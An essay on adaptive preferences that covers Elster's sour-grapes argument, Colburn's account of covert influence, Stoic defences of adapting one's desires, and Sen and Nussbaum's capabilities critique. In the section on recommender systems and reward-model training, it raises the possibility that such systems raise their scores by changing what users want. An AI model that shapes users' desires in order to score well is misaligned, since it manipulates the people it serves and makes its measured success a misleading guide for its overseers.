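# Adaptive preferences and AI that shapes the desires it then satisfies

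## What adaptive preferences are and why they matter for welfare

An adaptive preference is a preference a person has because of what she believes is or is not available to her. Philosophers and economists have argued about such preferences since the early 1980s, largely because much of welfare economics and moral theory measures how well a life goes by whether the person gets what she wants. If people come to want less because of their circumstances, that measure can rise even though their circumstances haven't changed. The same worry now applies to software that selects what people watch and read, or that talks with them, because it may change their tastes while serving them.

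The usual illustration is Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes. A hungry fox jumps at some grapes on a high vine, fails to reach them, and walks away saying they are sour and he doesn't need them. Suppose he means it and no longer wants them. Has he lost anything by not getting them?

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster named this phenomenon adaptive preference formation. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) uses the term for an unconscious fitting of desires to options, which he contrasts with the deliberate self-discipline of a Stoic or a Buddhist. He is criticizing utilitarianism, the view that the right policy is the one that produces the most welfare. In the book's title chapter, he writes that a utilitarian who measures welfare by satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, since the fox thinks them sour anyway. But the fox thinks them sour only because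 he is convinced that he will never eat them, so it is hard to use his opinion to justify keeping them from him.

The fable does not quite fit the concept, as Richard Holton notes in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book. The fox wrongly believes that the grapes are sour. He may still like ripe fruit, and would presumably want the grapes again if he learned the truth. A fox with an adaptive preference in the strict sense knows that the grapes are sweet but has stopped wanting them, or has even come to want not to eat them. Whether this second fox has lost anything is a harder question, and the answer depends on what well-being is.

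### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean whatever is good for a person in itself, not merely as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the standard division of theories of well-being into those based on pleasure, on desire and on a list of objective goods.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that its pleasure outweighs its pain. On this view, dropping the desire spares the fox frustration, so he is better off than a fox who goes on staring at the vine. But he would probably have enjoyed the grapes if someone had handed them to him, and a hedonist counts the missed enjoyment as a loss even if the fox never notices it. A survey that asked him how contented he felt would not detect this loss. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give a person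 whatever experiences she thought most enjoyable, without her knowing she was on it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things, not only to experience doing them. The thought experiment is not decisive, and the encyclopedia entry warns against dismissing hedonism after only a quick look at it.

A desire-satisfaction theory measures how well a person's life goes by how far her desires are fulfilled. A desire is fulfilled only if what she wants happens, so someone on the experience machine who wants to write a great novel doesn't fulfill that desire by believing she has written one. Economists adopted this view because pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed, and they hoped to infer preferences from choices. In its simplest form, the theory counts only a person's current desires, so it implies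 that a fox who no longer wants the grapes loses nothing by going without them. Adaptation is a harder problem for desire-satisfaction theories than for the other two families.

Philosophers have refined the simple theory in several ways, but the refinements give limited help with the fox. Adding up satisfied desires over a whole life faces a counterexample from Derek Parfit. He imagines a free, always available drug that causes a strong desire for itself every morning, gives no pleasure when taken and causes severe suffering when not taken. A user would satisfy a strong desire every day, but that does not seem to be a reason to start taking the drug. One response is to give priority to global preferences, which are about how one's life as a whole, or a large part of it, should go. Most people would prefer not to be addicts. But global preferences can also reflect narrow options. The encyclopedia's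 example is an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood and chooses to remain one because he has no conception of life outside as a cook or a gardener.

On a further revision of desire theory, the best life for a person is the one she would want if she had all the facts. This handles the case where the fox is wrong about the grapes, but not the case where he has the facts and has stopped caring. According to the same entry, a desire theorist also cannot claim that something benefits a person who does not want it, even if she would want it when informed. Anyone who claims that has adopted an objective theory.

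Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. If nourishment is on the list, a starving fox who goes without food is worse off even if he has stopped wanting grapes. Critics call this view elitist because its proponents seem to be telling people what is good for them over their own objections. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them. But this makes welfare depend on adapted preferences again, since a fox who has stopped wanting grapes would not benefit from them unless he tasted one and enjoyed it.

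### What the term covers

Writers on the subject apply "adaptive preference" and its relatives to changes that have rather different causes. The table separates six of them.

| Phenomenon | What changes | Everyday example | Do limited options explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sour grapes (adaptive preference formation) | The person unconsciously turns against something she cannot have | A man fails to get a job and concludes that he would have hated it | Yes |
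| Deprivation-induced contentment | People stop wanting what they lack, and report satisfaction | A tenant with no heating tells a survey that her flat is fine | Yes |
| Character planning | The person deliberately reshapes her desires to fit what she can have | A runner with a ruined knee sets out to become fond of swimming | Yes, and she knows it |
| Getting used to things | Feelings fade while the ranking of options stays put | A pay rise feels ordinary after six months, though its owner would not give it back | No |
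| Habit and addiction | Repetition strengthens the pull of something, with or without more enjoyment | A smoker reaches for a cigarette she barely enjoys | No |
| Learned taste | Experience reveals what there is to enjoy | A reluctant concert-goer comes to hear what the fuss is about | No |

Sour grapes, deprivation-induced contentment and character planning are grouped together because they have the same kind of explanation. As Colburn (2011) explains in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, a person has her preference because she believes some options are closed to her, not because of the qualities of the options left open. Getting used to things, addiction and learned taste don't require closed options and can come from plenty, so they are the more likely effects of a service that supplies people with a great deal of something.

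Writers on adaptive preferences also disagree about whether the concept involves a standard of how well off the person really is. Ingrid Robeyns, who works on the capability approach (an account of welfare in terms of people's real opportunities to do and be things), points out in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that Elster's notion involves no such standard and describes only a mental process. Writers on capabilities, following Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, worry instead that a deprived person reports more satisfaction than her circumstances warrant. The process can occur without this mismatch, since the man who failed to get the job may be well off where he is.

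People can also seem content while still having unsatisfied desires. *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (Breakey, 2010) sorts preference change into five mechanisms, three of which leave the original desire in place. A person may become convinced that a desire is morally wrong and refuse to act on it. In resignation, she still wants the thing but has learned that nothing she does brings it closer, or that her wants do not count as a reason for anyone to act. In what Breakey calls emotional besmirching, she works up a distaste for the thing and dwells on its defects, but the desire remains. Breakey thinks this is what happens in many of Elster's own examples, because the distaste tends to vanish as soon as the lover or the promotion becomes available. For a desire theorist, people who have buried a desire or given up on it still have an unsatisfied desire, unlike people who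 have really lost it, but a questionnaire may well record them all as content.

What replaces the old desire also matters. The fox at first prefers having the grapes to going without. He may then simply lose that desire and become indifferent. Or he may replace it, either with a preference for going without or with a desire for something else, such as the blackberries lower down. Holton remarks that a fox who positively wants not to eat the grapes has a *satisfied* desire. If we only add up satisfactions, this fox oddly ranks above the indifferent one, even though neither has eaten.

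Gaining a desire is different from replacing one. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, call a person's preferences complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Real people's preferences have gaps, and in a theory that allows for these gaps, preference change includes adding a missing comparison. A fox who has never encountered truffles neither wants them nor is indifferent to them. If someone introduces him to truffles and he comes to crave them, he has a created desire, meaning one that someone or something else brought about and that did not merely replace an earlier one. The desire that Parfit's drug produces every morning is another example.

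Not every adapted preference replaces an earlier one. The fox changed a desire it already had, but Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, extends the discussion to preferences that people first form under constraint. Someone whose options were always narrow may never have wanted anything else, so there may be no abandoned desire to find.

### Preferences and choices

A preference is a mental comparison, distinct from the act of choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a long dispute over whether economists need the mental state at all. On the revealed-preference approach, a person counts as ranking X at least as high as Y if she picks X from some set of options that also contains Y. This approach is attractive because it doesn't require access to her thoughts.

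A choice can show very little about what a person likes. If a woman takes a night cleaning job because the alternative is no income, her choice shows that she ranks the job above destitution. It doesn't show that she likes the job or that her desires have adapted to it, and she may loathe every shift. People also choose for reasons other than liking. In the encyclopedia entry's example, a dinner guest named Erna declines the last apple in the bowl out of politeness but would take it if there were also an orange, even though her appetite for apples is the same in both cases.

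Adaptive preferences are particularly hard to infer from choices because they concern options that the person believes she cannot have, and these are not among the options she chooses from. The fox never gets to choose between eating the grapes and leaving them, so we can't tell from his choices which he prefers. We have to ask him, but whether to accept his answer may be the question in dispute.

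Observers can also make the opposite error, assuming that poor people who put up with bad conditions have adapted their desires when they are merely making the best of their options. Robeyns, drawing on the philosopher Serene Khader, lists this among the standard mistakes, along with missing the trade-offs people make between different parts of their welfare. Robeyns thinks adaptation is real, but also quotes the development researcher David Clark's judgement that there is only limited evidence for it. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) proposes replacing the word "preferences" here with four others: beliefs, choices, desires and values. A false belief may need only a correction, but trying to change a person's values can do her real psychological damage because they are bound up with her sense of who she is.

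### Recommenders, chat assistants and their scores

A recommender system is software that chooses what each user sees from a stock of items too large to browse. It might choose the next video, the order of posts in a feed or a row of products. The operator logs how each user responds to items, such as what she clicks, how long she watches and what she hides. The operator then uses the logs to fit a statistical model that predicts how likely she is to respond in each of those ways to each candidate item. The system combines these predictions into a single score for each item, shows her the highest-scoring items, and adds her reactions to the log.

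Developers first train a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants and companion apps, to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. They then tune it on human ratings. Usually, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use these judgements to build a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They fit the reward model so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B rises with r(A) − r(B), and then adjust the language model until its answers earn higher scores. The raters are often paid contractors, but a company can also use signals from its customers, such as a thumbs-up or the length of a conversation.

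Either way, the developers choose a reward function, which assigns a score to each outcome, and train the system to maximise that score. When the score consists of users' responses, it is evidence of their welfare only to the extent that those responses are. A click shows that a user preferred one item to the others on her screen, all of which the system selected. A high rating may mean that the answer was good, or that the rater has grown used to answers of that kind.

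This kind of score can rise because the system has found something the user already wanted. It can also rise through preference influence, a change in what she wants relative to what she would have wanted without the system. We can't tell from the score alone which has happened. Whether training gives systems an incentive to change their users is a separate question, partly technical and partly empirical, but even an accidental change would leave us unsure what the higher score was worth.

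What follows addresses two questions. The first is whether the origin of a desire affects the value of satisfying it. This question arises in the fable of the fox and the grapes even though no second party is involved, since nobody hung the grapes high to change the fox's tastes. The second is whether satisfying a desire can benefit someone if whoever satisfies it also produced it, as when one person gives another a craving for truffles and then supplies them.

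## Is it irrational or wise to fit desires to one's options?

Elster uses the fable to ask why satisfied wants should decide what is just if a process that pre-empts the choice has shaped those wants. Suppose an orchard owner has one bunch of grapes to give away, and an old fox and a young fox both want it. Either fox will stop wanting grapes within a week if he gets none. The owner can give the bunch to either fox or eat it himself, and a week later neither fox will want grapes he doesn't have. If the owner considers only frustrated wants, he will find no reason against any of these three choices, and he can defend whichever one he made by pointing out that nobody is complaining.

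Elster directs this argument at every variety of utilitarianism, whether it assesses single acts or general rules and whether it totals or averages welfare, because all of them take people's wants as given.

But the argument applies equally to a fox who calmly trains himself to stop wanting grapes. His contentment also results from the owner's decision, so it can't justify that decision either. Yet Elster doesn't object to this kind of character planning and, as Breakey points out, even accepts as valid the doctrine that freedom can consist in embracing the inevitable. To explain what is wrong with the fable's fox, Elster must also argue that the fox's new preference is not autonomous, meaning roughly that it isn't his own.

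This charge goes beyond economists' usual idea of rationality. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, distinguishes a thin and a broad theory of rationality in Elster's work. The thin theory takes a person's preferences and feasible options as given and requires little more than consistency. A fox who no longer wants grapes and walks away from them is consistent. The broad theory also requires the beliefs and preferences themselves to be rational. Elster judges beliefs by the available evidence and desires by their autonomy, which he describes as "being for desires what judgment is for belief".

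But Elster never says what autonomy is. According to Colburn, he considers defining it by pointing to people who seem to control how their desires form, or as a property of desires that people have deliberately chosen, and rejects both. He settles for calling it a "mere residual", meaning what is left after we set aside the desires shaped by certain irrational mechanisms. Colburn objects that this is circular, because sour grapes is supposed to be bad for undermining autonomy, but autonomy is defined only as the absence of sour grapes and similar mechanisms.

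### Telling sour grapes from character planning

Elster might still avoid circularity if he could explain how the fox in the fable differs from one that trains its own desires. Both change their desires because something is out of reach. Elster offers several contrasts, but Colburn finds none of them adequate.

Two of the contrasts between sour grapes and character planning are only rules of thumb. Elster observes that sour grapes tends to overshoot. The fox comes to despise the grapes, though indifference would have spared him the frustration, whereas a character planner can aim for exactly the adjustment she needs. He also observes that sour grapes usually involves downgrading what is unavailable, while planners upgrade what is available. Colburn thinks it uncharitable to read these as definitions, and exceptions are easy to find. A tenant may grow fond of a cramped flat without noticing,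 and a man getting over a former lover may deliberately dwell on her faults.

*Adaptation of Tastes to Constraints* (Welsch, 2005) models a person's preferences as weights on goals, and these weights shift as some goals become harder to attain than others. In the model, whether she turns against a harder goal or overcompensates depends on how easily other goals can replace it. If two goals are close enough substitutes, the harder one ends up with no weight. This result applies to a model, not to actual people, but it shows how the same process could lead someone to downgrade one thing and overvalue another.

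Elster's more serious proposals distinguish sour grapes from character planning by how the desires change. He calls sour grapes a "purely causal process", whereas the planner uses conscious strategies to change her desires. Colburn replies that conscious strategies are causes too. If a woman takes lessons to become fond of swimming, her plan works only if the lessons affect her. Elster gives no argument that character planning escapes physical causation, and unless it does, both processes are causal in the same sense.

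Most desires form unconsciously. People rarely set out to make themselves hungry, and only occasionally have to cultivate a wish to sleep at the end of the day. If the desires produced by sour grapes were non-autonomous just because they form, as Elster puts it, behind the person's back, then the desire to eat would nearly always be non-autonomous too.

Elster's remaining proposal is that drives shape the fox's preferences, while desires about desires shape the planner's. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't has a desire about a desire. The philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin built an influential account of autonomy on such higher-order desires. For Dworkin, people are autonomous when they can reflect on their ordinary desires and use their higher-order ones to accept them or try to change them. If Elster borrowed this account, he could say that the fox's new preference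 is bad because the fox would reject it if he reflected on it.

Colburn gives this proposal the most attention because it at least connects the distinction to a theory of autonomy. But it still misclassifies some cases. He imagines someone who is always very hungry and deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can eat as much as possible. She is clearly planning her character, but she does it to serve a drive.

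The philosopher Marilyn Friedman gives the harder case. A woman's upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband to a degree that we would call oppressive. She strongly desires not to wash the dishes, but she also strongly desires not to have such disobedient desires. On Dworkin's account the second desire has authority over the first, so she becomes more autonomous by suppressing her reluctance to do the dishes. Friedman thinks it may well be the other way round, and that the reluctance is the more authentic part of her.

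Colburn adds that the wife's wish to be obedient could itself be an adaptive preference, acquired perhaps because her society offers so little to an independent-minded woman. Whether this ever happens is a question for psychologists. But the proposal that Elster might borrow from Dworkin rules it out, because any process in which a higher-order desire brings a lower-order one into line counts as character planning by definition. Defenders of Dworkin have modified his theory to deal with cases like Friedman's, and critics have found new cases. Colburn thinks this exchange leaves out the more basic question of why anyone's desires about desires should have authority.

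### Covert influence

Colburn's own proposal starts from a different account of autonomy. A person is autonomous if she decides for herself what is valuable and lives by that decision. Deciding for herself has two conditions.

The condition of endorsement requires that a person would judge some things to be valuable if she reflected on what to pursue in life. She need not have actually done so. Colburn gives the example of a gifted geneticist and pianist who devotes herself to curing cancer without weighing it against a concert career. If she knew of the alternative and could explain her choice when asked, she has implicitly endorsed that choice.

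Independence requires that her reflection be free from factors that would make the decision not really hers. Parents, teachers and friends influence everyone, so it can't require freedom from all influence. Dworkin listed hypnosis, subliminal messages and manipulative persuasion as influences that subvert reflection, but admitted that he had no general account of what they have in common. Colburn's answer is that they are covert, meaning that they explain a person's preference only as long as she is unaware of them.

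He illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema inserts single frames advertising ice cream into a film. People who came in with no particular wish for ice cream want some by the interval. If asked why, they will say that ice cream is delicious, or that the room is warm. An observer who knows about the frames will explain their desire without mentioning those reasons.

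If the manager confesses, some people may find that they have their own reasons for wanting ice cream, and those reasons then explain the desire. Others may disown the desire, which then becomes an unwelcome craving. In both cases, the frames alone no longer explain a sincere preference, so they could do so only while the audience didn't know about them.

Colburn thinks this matters because we normally give some authority to people's own explanations of their commitments. If a man says he practises the harp because he set himself the goal of playing it well, other people will usually explain it the same way. But if a cult has brainwashed a woman, other people will explain why she joined without relying on her account of seeing the light, which is why Colburn denies that she decided for herself.

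The fable's fox seems to fit the same pattern. He says he doesn't want the grapes because they are sour. He could not sincerely keep saying this if he knew that he believes they are sour only because he can't reach them. A character planner, by contrast, knows what she is doing and why. Colburn concludes that adaptive preference formation is always covert and character planning never is. This would give Elster what he lacked, which was a way to distinguish the two and an explanation of why adaptive preference formation is bad.

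### Does the test catch harmless adaptation too?

Ordinary bodily desires pass Colburn's test. A man can learn that his hunger comes from an empty stomach and remain just as hungry. So the cause of his hunger isn't covert, even if the hunger arose unconsciously.

Unconscious adaptation to closed options is harder to judge. Suppose the only bakery in a village stops making rye bread, and a customer who loved rye gradually comes to prefer white. A year later, a neighbour points out what happened. The customer laughs, agrees that this must be why, and says she still prefers white. Has the bakery covertly influenced her?

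In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) argues that Colburn has not shown anything to be wrong with covertly formed preferences. One of his complaints is that Colburn neglects the difference between what explains how a preference arose and what explains why a person keeps it. The bakery's decision explains how the customer came to prefer white bread, and the hidden frames help explain how the cinema audience came to want ice cream. Nothing these people learn later can change that history, so if "explanation" refers to origins, even the frames don't count as covert. If it refers to what sustains the preference now, the customer's taste for white bread seems unobjectionable, because she keeps it after learning of the bakery's decision.

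Bruckner also suspects that Colburn confuses causes with justifications. Being unable to get rye doesn't justify the judgement that white bread tastes better, but plenty of unobjectionable tastes have causes that don't justify them. A woman may love opera because someone she loved at nineteen took her to it, and she may know this and not mind.

One way to save Colburn's account is to count a covertly formed preference as defective only if the person would disown it on learning how it arose. Bruckner reads Colburn as sympathetic to this change. The customer's preference would then not count as defective. But the hiddenness of the cause would no longer make a preference defective, and would matter only because it delays the person's own judgment of the preference.

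I think the test also reaches less far than Colburn claims.

Colburn's argument that adaptive preference formation is covert works for the fable's fox because he has come to believe that the grapes are sour, and he couldn't keep that belief if he knew where it came from. A fox who knows that the grapes are sweet and has merely stopped wanting them has no such belief to lose. He can say "I stopped wanting them because I couldn't reach them" and go on not wanting them. So it is doubtful that adaptive preference formation is always covert. Bruckner suggests a more charitable reading, on which Colburn has identified what is wrong with some adaptive preferences and the others may be fine.

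Some troubling cases also pass the test because nothing in them is hidden. The philosopher David Zimmerman worries about self-abnegation, in which someone responds to a drastic loss of options by knowingly trying to eliminate every desire that makes her unhappy. Colburn answers that character planning can support autonomy, but only if the person would, on reflection, approve of the character she is aiming at.

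### The case for wanting what one can have

La Fontaine ends his version of the fable, which Elster prints at the head of his chapter, by asking whether the fox's response was not better than complaining. The Stoics and Epicureans, the two main ethical schools of the Hellenistic period, would have had some sympathy with the question. Breakey calls the process they recommended "Hellenistic adaptation". A person finds that a desire is unlikely to make her happy, usually because she has little chance of fulfilling it, and she loses the desire rather than merely acting on a different one.

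Breakey finds several benefits in fitting desires to one's options. Someone who wants what she can't get will be disappointed, and before that she will be anxious because the outcome is out of her hands. Epicurus thought that freedom from such anxiety was a distinct pleasure. Some wants are also unpleasant to have, like an itch, and she can't relieve a hopeless one by satisfying it. Finally, a hopeless pursuit takes time and effort away from everything else she cares about.

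The Stoics also thought that fitting desires to one's options could protect autonomy, whereas Elster worried that it undermined autonomy. Epictetus, who had been a slave, wrote that whoever can give or withhold what you want is your master. On this view, the fox loses control of his life by continuing to long for the grapes, because his happiness then depends on the owner of the vine.

Elster thinks very few adaptive preferences arise through the deliberate effort the Stoics recommended. Breakey replies that many cases fall between Stoic training and a process people are entirely unaware of. People burn old photographs, tell themselves to grow up, or force themselves out of the house after a break-up. They have some idea of what they are doing and why, and it isn't clear why that wouldn't be enough for autonomy.

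Elster's chapter also opens with a remark by the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, who says that the fox's verdict on the grapes would be good Buddhism if it didn't rest on an illusion about the object. For Kolm, the illusion to expose is in desire itself. The Stoics likewise held that distress over things like wealth comes from overrating them. Stoics and Buddhists would give the fox the same advice even if he could easily reach the grapes. Strictly speaking, then, a successful Stoic or Buddhist may not have an adaptive preference, because her attitude comes from her view of desire and its objects rather than from what she can get.

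Bruckner defends adaptive preferences without relying on any such philosophy of life. In his earlier article on the subject, he proposed that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. Breakey explains that the test for Bruckner is whether she could autonomously keep the preference, however she acquired it. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She is now free of them and still loves the game. Stopping her from playing would harm her, even though she did not choose to love tennis.

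Since most people want to be happy, Breakey expects them to endorse most preferences they adapted for the sake of happiness, except when they misjudged their options. In an example he takes from Epictetus, fourteen-year-old girls conclude from men's flattery that their only prospects lie in pleasing men, so they devote themselves to their appearance. They might not endorse what they have come to want if they knew what else they could do and how briefly such happiness lasts.

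Colburn and Bruckner therefore agree that a person's disposition to endorse a preference matters, but they disagree about whether the preference's history can count against it even when she would endorse it. Bruckner has since moved some way towards Colburn and would now require the person to reflect on how the preference arose as well as on what it is for. The wife in Friedman's example remains a problem for this revised test, because she may consider her upbringing carefully and approve of it by standards that the same upbringing gave her. The problem is worse when someone has set out to produce the endorsement along with the desire.

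### Changing one's mind about the grapes

Most defenders of adaptation agree that the fable's fox makes a mistake. In Breakey's view, the fox changes his understanding of reality to fit his preferences. The Hellenistic philosopher instead changes her preferences to fit reality as she understands it. Breakey thinks that a woman in an illiberal society can rationally decide that she doesn't want a career, and that her decision can be autonomous in some important senses. But he thinks she makes the fox's mistake if she concludes that a career would be wrong for any woman, including her daughters in a freer society.

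In *Sour Grapes and Character Planning*, Bovens (1992) argues that sour grapes is a mistake because it leaves a person with an incoherent set of preferences, which character planning does not. Suppose a man fails to get a well-paid job in the city and comes to prefer the small-town job he got. If this is sour grapes, he has changed his ranking of the two jobs but not his reasons for ranking jobs, and he still puts pay first when he considers jobs in general. A character planner would also revise his reasons. He would come to care more about a quiet life and less about money, and this would show when he advised a friend or considered his next job.

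Colburn sets this proposal aside, citing Zimmerman's complaint that it focuses on the content of the preferences and so misses important kinds of adaptation. It seems possible for someone to revise all his reasons without noticing, purely because the city turned him down. His preferences would then be coherent, but that would not resolve Elster's concern.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) builds on Bovens and is partly a reply to Dale Dorsey, who claims that adaptation never explains what is wrong with a preference. The article distinguishes a person's judgements about particular respects in which options differ from her overall judgement about what to do. In one example, a buyer with a long commute ranks fuel efficiency above an elegant interior, but then the efficient car becomes unavailable. If she now decides that fuel efficiency matters less, she has made an error,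 because she valued it for her commute, which is as long as ever. Unavailability can still properly affect her overall judgement. She can buy the elegant car and be glad to have it, while admitting that the other would have suited her better.

This diagnosis fits the car buyer well, but it is less clear that it applies to deeper changes. The diagnosis depends on Elster's comparison of desires with beliefs. A man who believes that his business will succeed because the belief cheers him up is irrational, since being cheerful is no evidence of success. If desires should likewise respond only to the merits of their objects, then whether something is out of reach is irrelevant to how much one should want it. A Stoic or an Epicurean would reply that a person also has to live with her desires, and that a desire's effect on her life is a good reason to drop it. She can do this without believing anything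 false about its object.

In *A Choice Pump Argument for Adaptive Preferences*, Costella (2020) thinks that much of this debate confuses what is rational with what is good for a person, and doubts that autonomy is a criterion of rationality. She proposes instead that adaptation is irrational when it extends from preferences among options to preferences about which options to have. Someone who could once have become a lawyer, a doctor or a teacher, and can now only teach, may reasonably come to like teaching best. But it would be irrational for that person to prefer having only that option to having all three. This helps explain why it is odd for the contented fox to be glad that the vine is high. The proposal needs exceptions, though, since a recovering alcoholic has good reason to prefer a town without a bar.

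### Could someone have lowered the vine?

None of these tests takes account of why the option is closed. Yet in the prayer used by Alcoholics Anonymous, which Elster also quotes at the head of his chapter, people ask for serenity about what they cannot change, courage to change what they can, and the wisdom to know the difference. Nobody is preventing us from flying like birds, and Breakey notes that even Martha Nussbaum, a leading critic of adaptive preferences, thinks we are better off for having given up that childhood wish.

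Suppose an airline rejects two people who want to be pilots, Tom because he is colour-blind and Ruth because it doesn't hire women. Both become aircraft engineers, and after a few years neither wants to fly. They know what happened, believe nothing false about flying, and on reflection are content to have moved on. Both preferences are rational by Bruckner's standard, and neither is covert by Colburn's. The Hellenistic argument also applies to both, since Ruth would have gained nothing by spending those years in frustration.

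But the airline can't cite Ruth's contentment in defence of its rule, because the rule produced it. Breakey accepts this. He thinks an adapted preference gives other people good reason to respect what a person consents to for herself, but is not a good basis for deciding what opportunities she or anyone else should have. Ruth's situation made it sensible for her to stop wanting to fly, and another woman may not be in that situation. On this point he and Elster are much closer than they seem, because Elster originally asked what justifies an allocation, while the Stoics asked how to live with one.

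Their advice does carry a risk when the constraint can be removed. Ruth may give up before learning whether the airline would have changed its rule under pressure. If every woman it rejected adapted as well as she did, the airline would receive no complaints, and its managers might sincerely conclude that women don't want to fly.

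## The capabilities case against measuring welfare by contentment

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thinks inequality within families can persist because nobody complains. A wife who puts her family's welfare before her own is unlikely to object if she gets less food and medical care than her husband. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), Sen argues that severe inequalities often last because the people who lose by them accept them as legitimate. He warns against taking a lack of protest as evidence of equality.

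Sen is partly replying to writers who doubted that the idea of personal welfare makes sense in some traditional societies. They said that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer by describing how her family was doing. Sen accepts that this may happen. But an undernourished woman is badly off whether or not she has ever thought about her own welfare. Her way of thinking can also change, for instance if she takes paid work outside the home or the position of women becomes a political issue.

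Sen uses the same idea against utilitarianism. He thinks it makes good sense for someone with no prospect of a better life to enjoy small mercies and to want only what seems feasible, since this spares her disappointment. So he can agree with much of what the Stoics said about living with constraints. But he objects when an economist measures her welfare by her happiness or her satisfied desires, because these hardly reflect her deprivation, though she is as underfed or overworked as before.

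Sen would judge a person's welfare by her functionings and capabilities rather than her contentment. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, reading, or appearing in public without shame. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Sen also separates a person's well-being from her success in achieving her goals, because some of those goals concern other people. A mother who goes hungry so that her children can eat gets what she wants, but her own well-being suffers. So Sen would have a reason not to measure well-being by satisfied desires even if people's desires never adapted to their circumstances.

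Researchers can measure some functionings, such as survival, without asking anyone how she feels, which is an advantage of this approach. In the 1980s, India had about 93 women for every 100 men, while Africa had about 102. Sen calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio had matched Africa's, and he attributed such gaps partly to unequal care. These figures are strong evidence that many women were deprived, but they don't measure how content the women were.

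### Jayamma and the list of central capabilities

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum develops the argument through the lives of particular women, including Jayamma, an Indian labourer at a brick kiln. As Nussbaum describes it, the kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Jayamma's husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children from her wages. She also did all the housework. She did not complain about any of this, or spend time yearning for something different. To Nussbaum, Jayamma seemed to lack even the sense that anyone was wronging her.

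Nussbaum contrasts Jayamma with Vasanti, who earned a small income making eyeholes for the hooks on sari tops. Vasanti's brothers had lent her money for a second sewing machine, but she disliked depending on them because their support could stop at any time. According to a lecture by Nussbaum (2012), a women's organization helped her get a bank loan, which she used to repay them. Vasanti wanted more independence than she had, and a measure based on desires would have detected this, though it might have missed Jayamma.

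It is less clear that Jayamma was content. She knew the arrangements at the kiln would not change, so complaining would have been a waste of effort. Sen warned against treating silence as evidence of equality, and it is no better as evidence of satisfaction. She may have been resigned in Breakey's sense, still preferring fair pay but no longer expecting it, or she may have had no view about fair pay. H. E. Baber, a philosopher who defends preference-based theories of welfare, reads Nussbaum's cases as women making the best of bad options.

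Nussbaum's answer to such cases is a list of ten central capabilities:

- life of normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, meaning the ability to form a view of the good and plan one's life
- affiliation with other people
- living in relation to other species
- play
- control over one's environment, both political and material

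Nussbaum thinks a political order is decent only if it secures a threshold level of each capability for everyone. The last item on her list of capabilities includes the right to seek employment on an equal basis with others, so the kiln's treatment of women fails this standard whatever Jayamma thinks of it.

Nussbaum's list includes goods regardless of whether people currently want them. Nussbaum (2001) accepts this in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, where she argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy and that her list contains many things that people over the ages have preferred not to grant.

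Sen agrees that desires do not settle how well off someone is, but he has refused to supply a fixed list of capabilities. He thinks the choice of capabilities and their weights depends on the purpose of the assessment, and that each society should work them out by public reasoning. He can point to Jayamma's low pay and long hours, but how much they matter compared with other things is for her society to discuss. Nussbaum can assess Jayamma's situation before that discussion because she has a fixed list, though she has to defend it.

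Nussbaum also has to avoid a circular defence of her list of capabilities. As Robeyns explains in her LibreTexts chapter, Nussbaum considers people's preferences adaptive when they don't want items on the list because injustice, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed what they want. If a critic objects that many women don't value political participation, Nussbaum can't dismiss their view as adaptive merely because participation is on the list. Otherwise, no disagreement could count against the list. She needs separate evidence that injustice or ignorance produced their view.

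### Poor evidence of welfare, or no part of it?

Sen and Nussbaum share an argument that can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

1. People who live with lasting deprivation tend to reduce their desires to what seems feasible. (Empirical)
2. Someone who has done this reports more contentment, and has fewer frustrated desires, than an equally deprived person who has not. (Empirical)
3. Reducing her desires does not in itself make her better nourished, healthier or freer. (Empirical)
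4. Being undernourished, ill or shut out of public life is bad for her whether or not she minds it. (Evaluative)
5. Therefore, a measure based on contentment or satisfied desires makes her seem better off than she is.

People often draw two conclusions from this argument. One is that contentment is poor evidence of welfare, so surveys of how people feel will mislead us about who is badly off. The other is that contentment does not constitute welfare, so a person could be perfectly content and still have a bad life.

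A hedonist can accept that contentment surveys can mismeasure welfare and still hold that only pleasure matters to it, because a survey can miss lost enjoyment, as it would with the fox in the sour-grapes fable. A desire theorist can accept the same criticism and still hold that only satisfying desires matters, because a survey may record people as content when they have only given up on a desire.

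One can also accept the second conclusion without the first. A thermometer reading doesn't constitute a fever, but it is good evidence of one. If hungry people reliably reported less contentment than well-fed people, a contentment survey would be a reasonable way to find hunger, even for someone who agreed with Sen about why hunger is bad.

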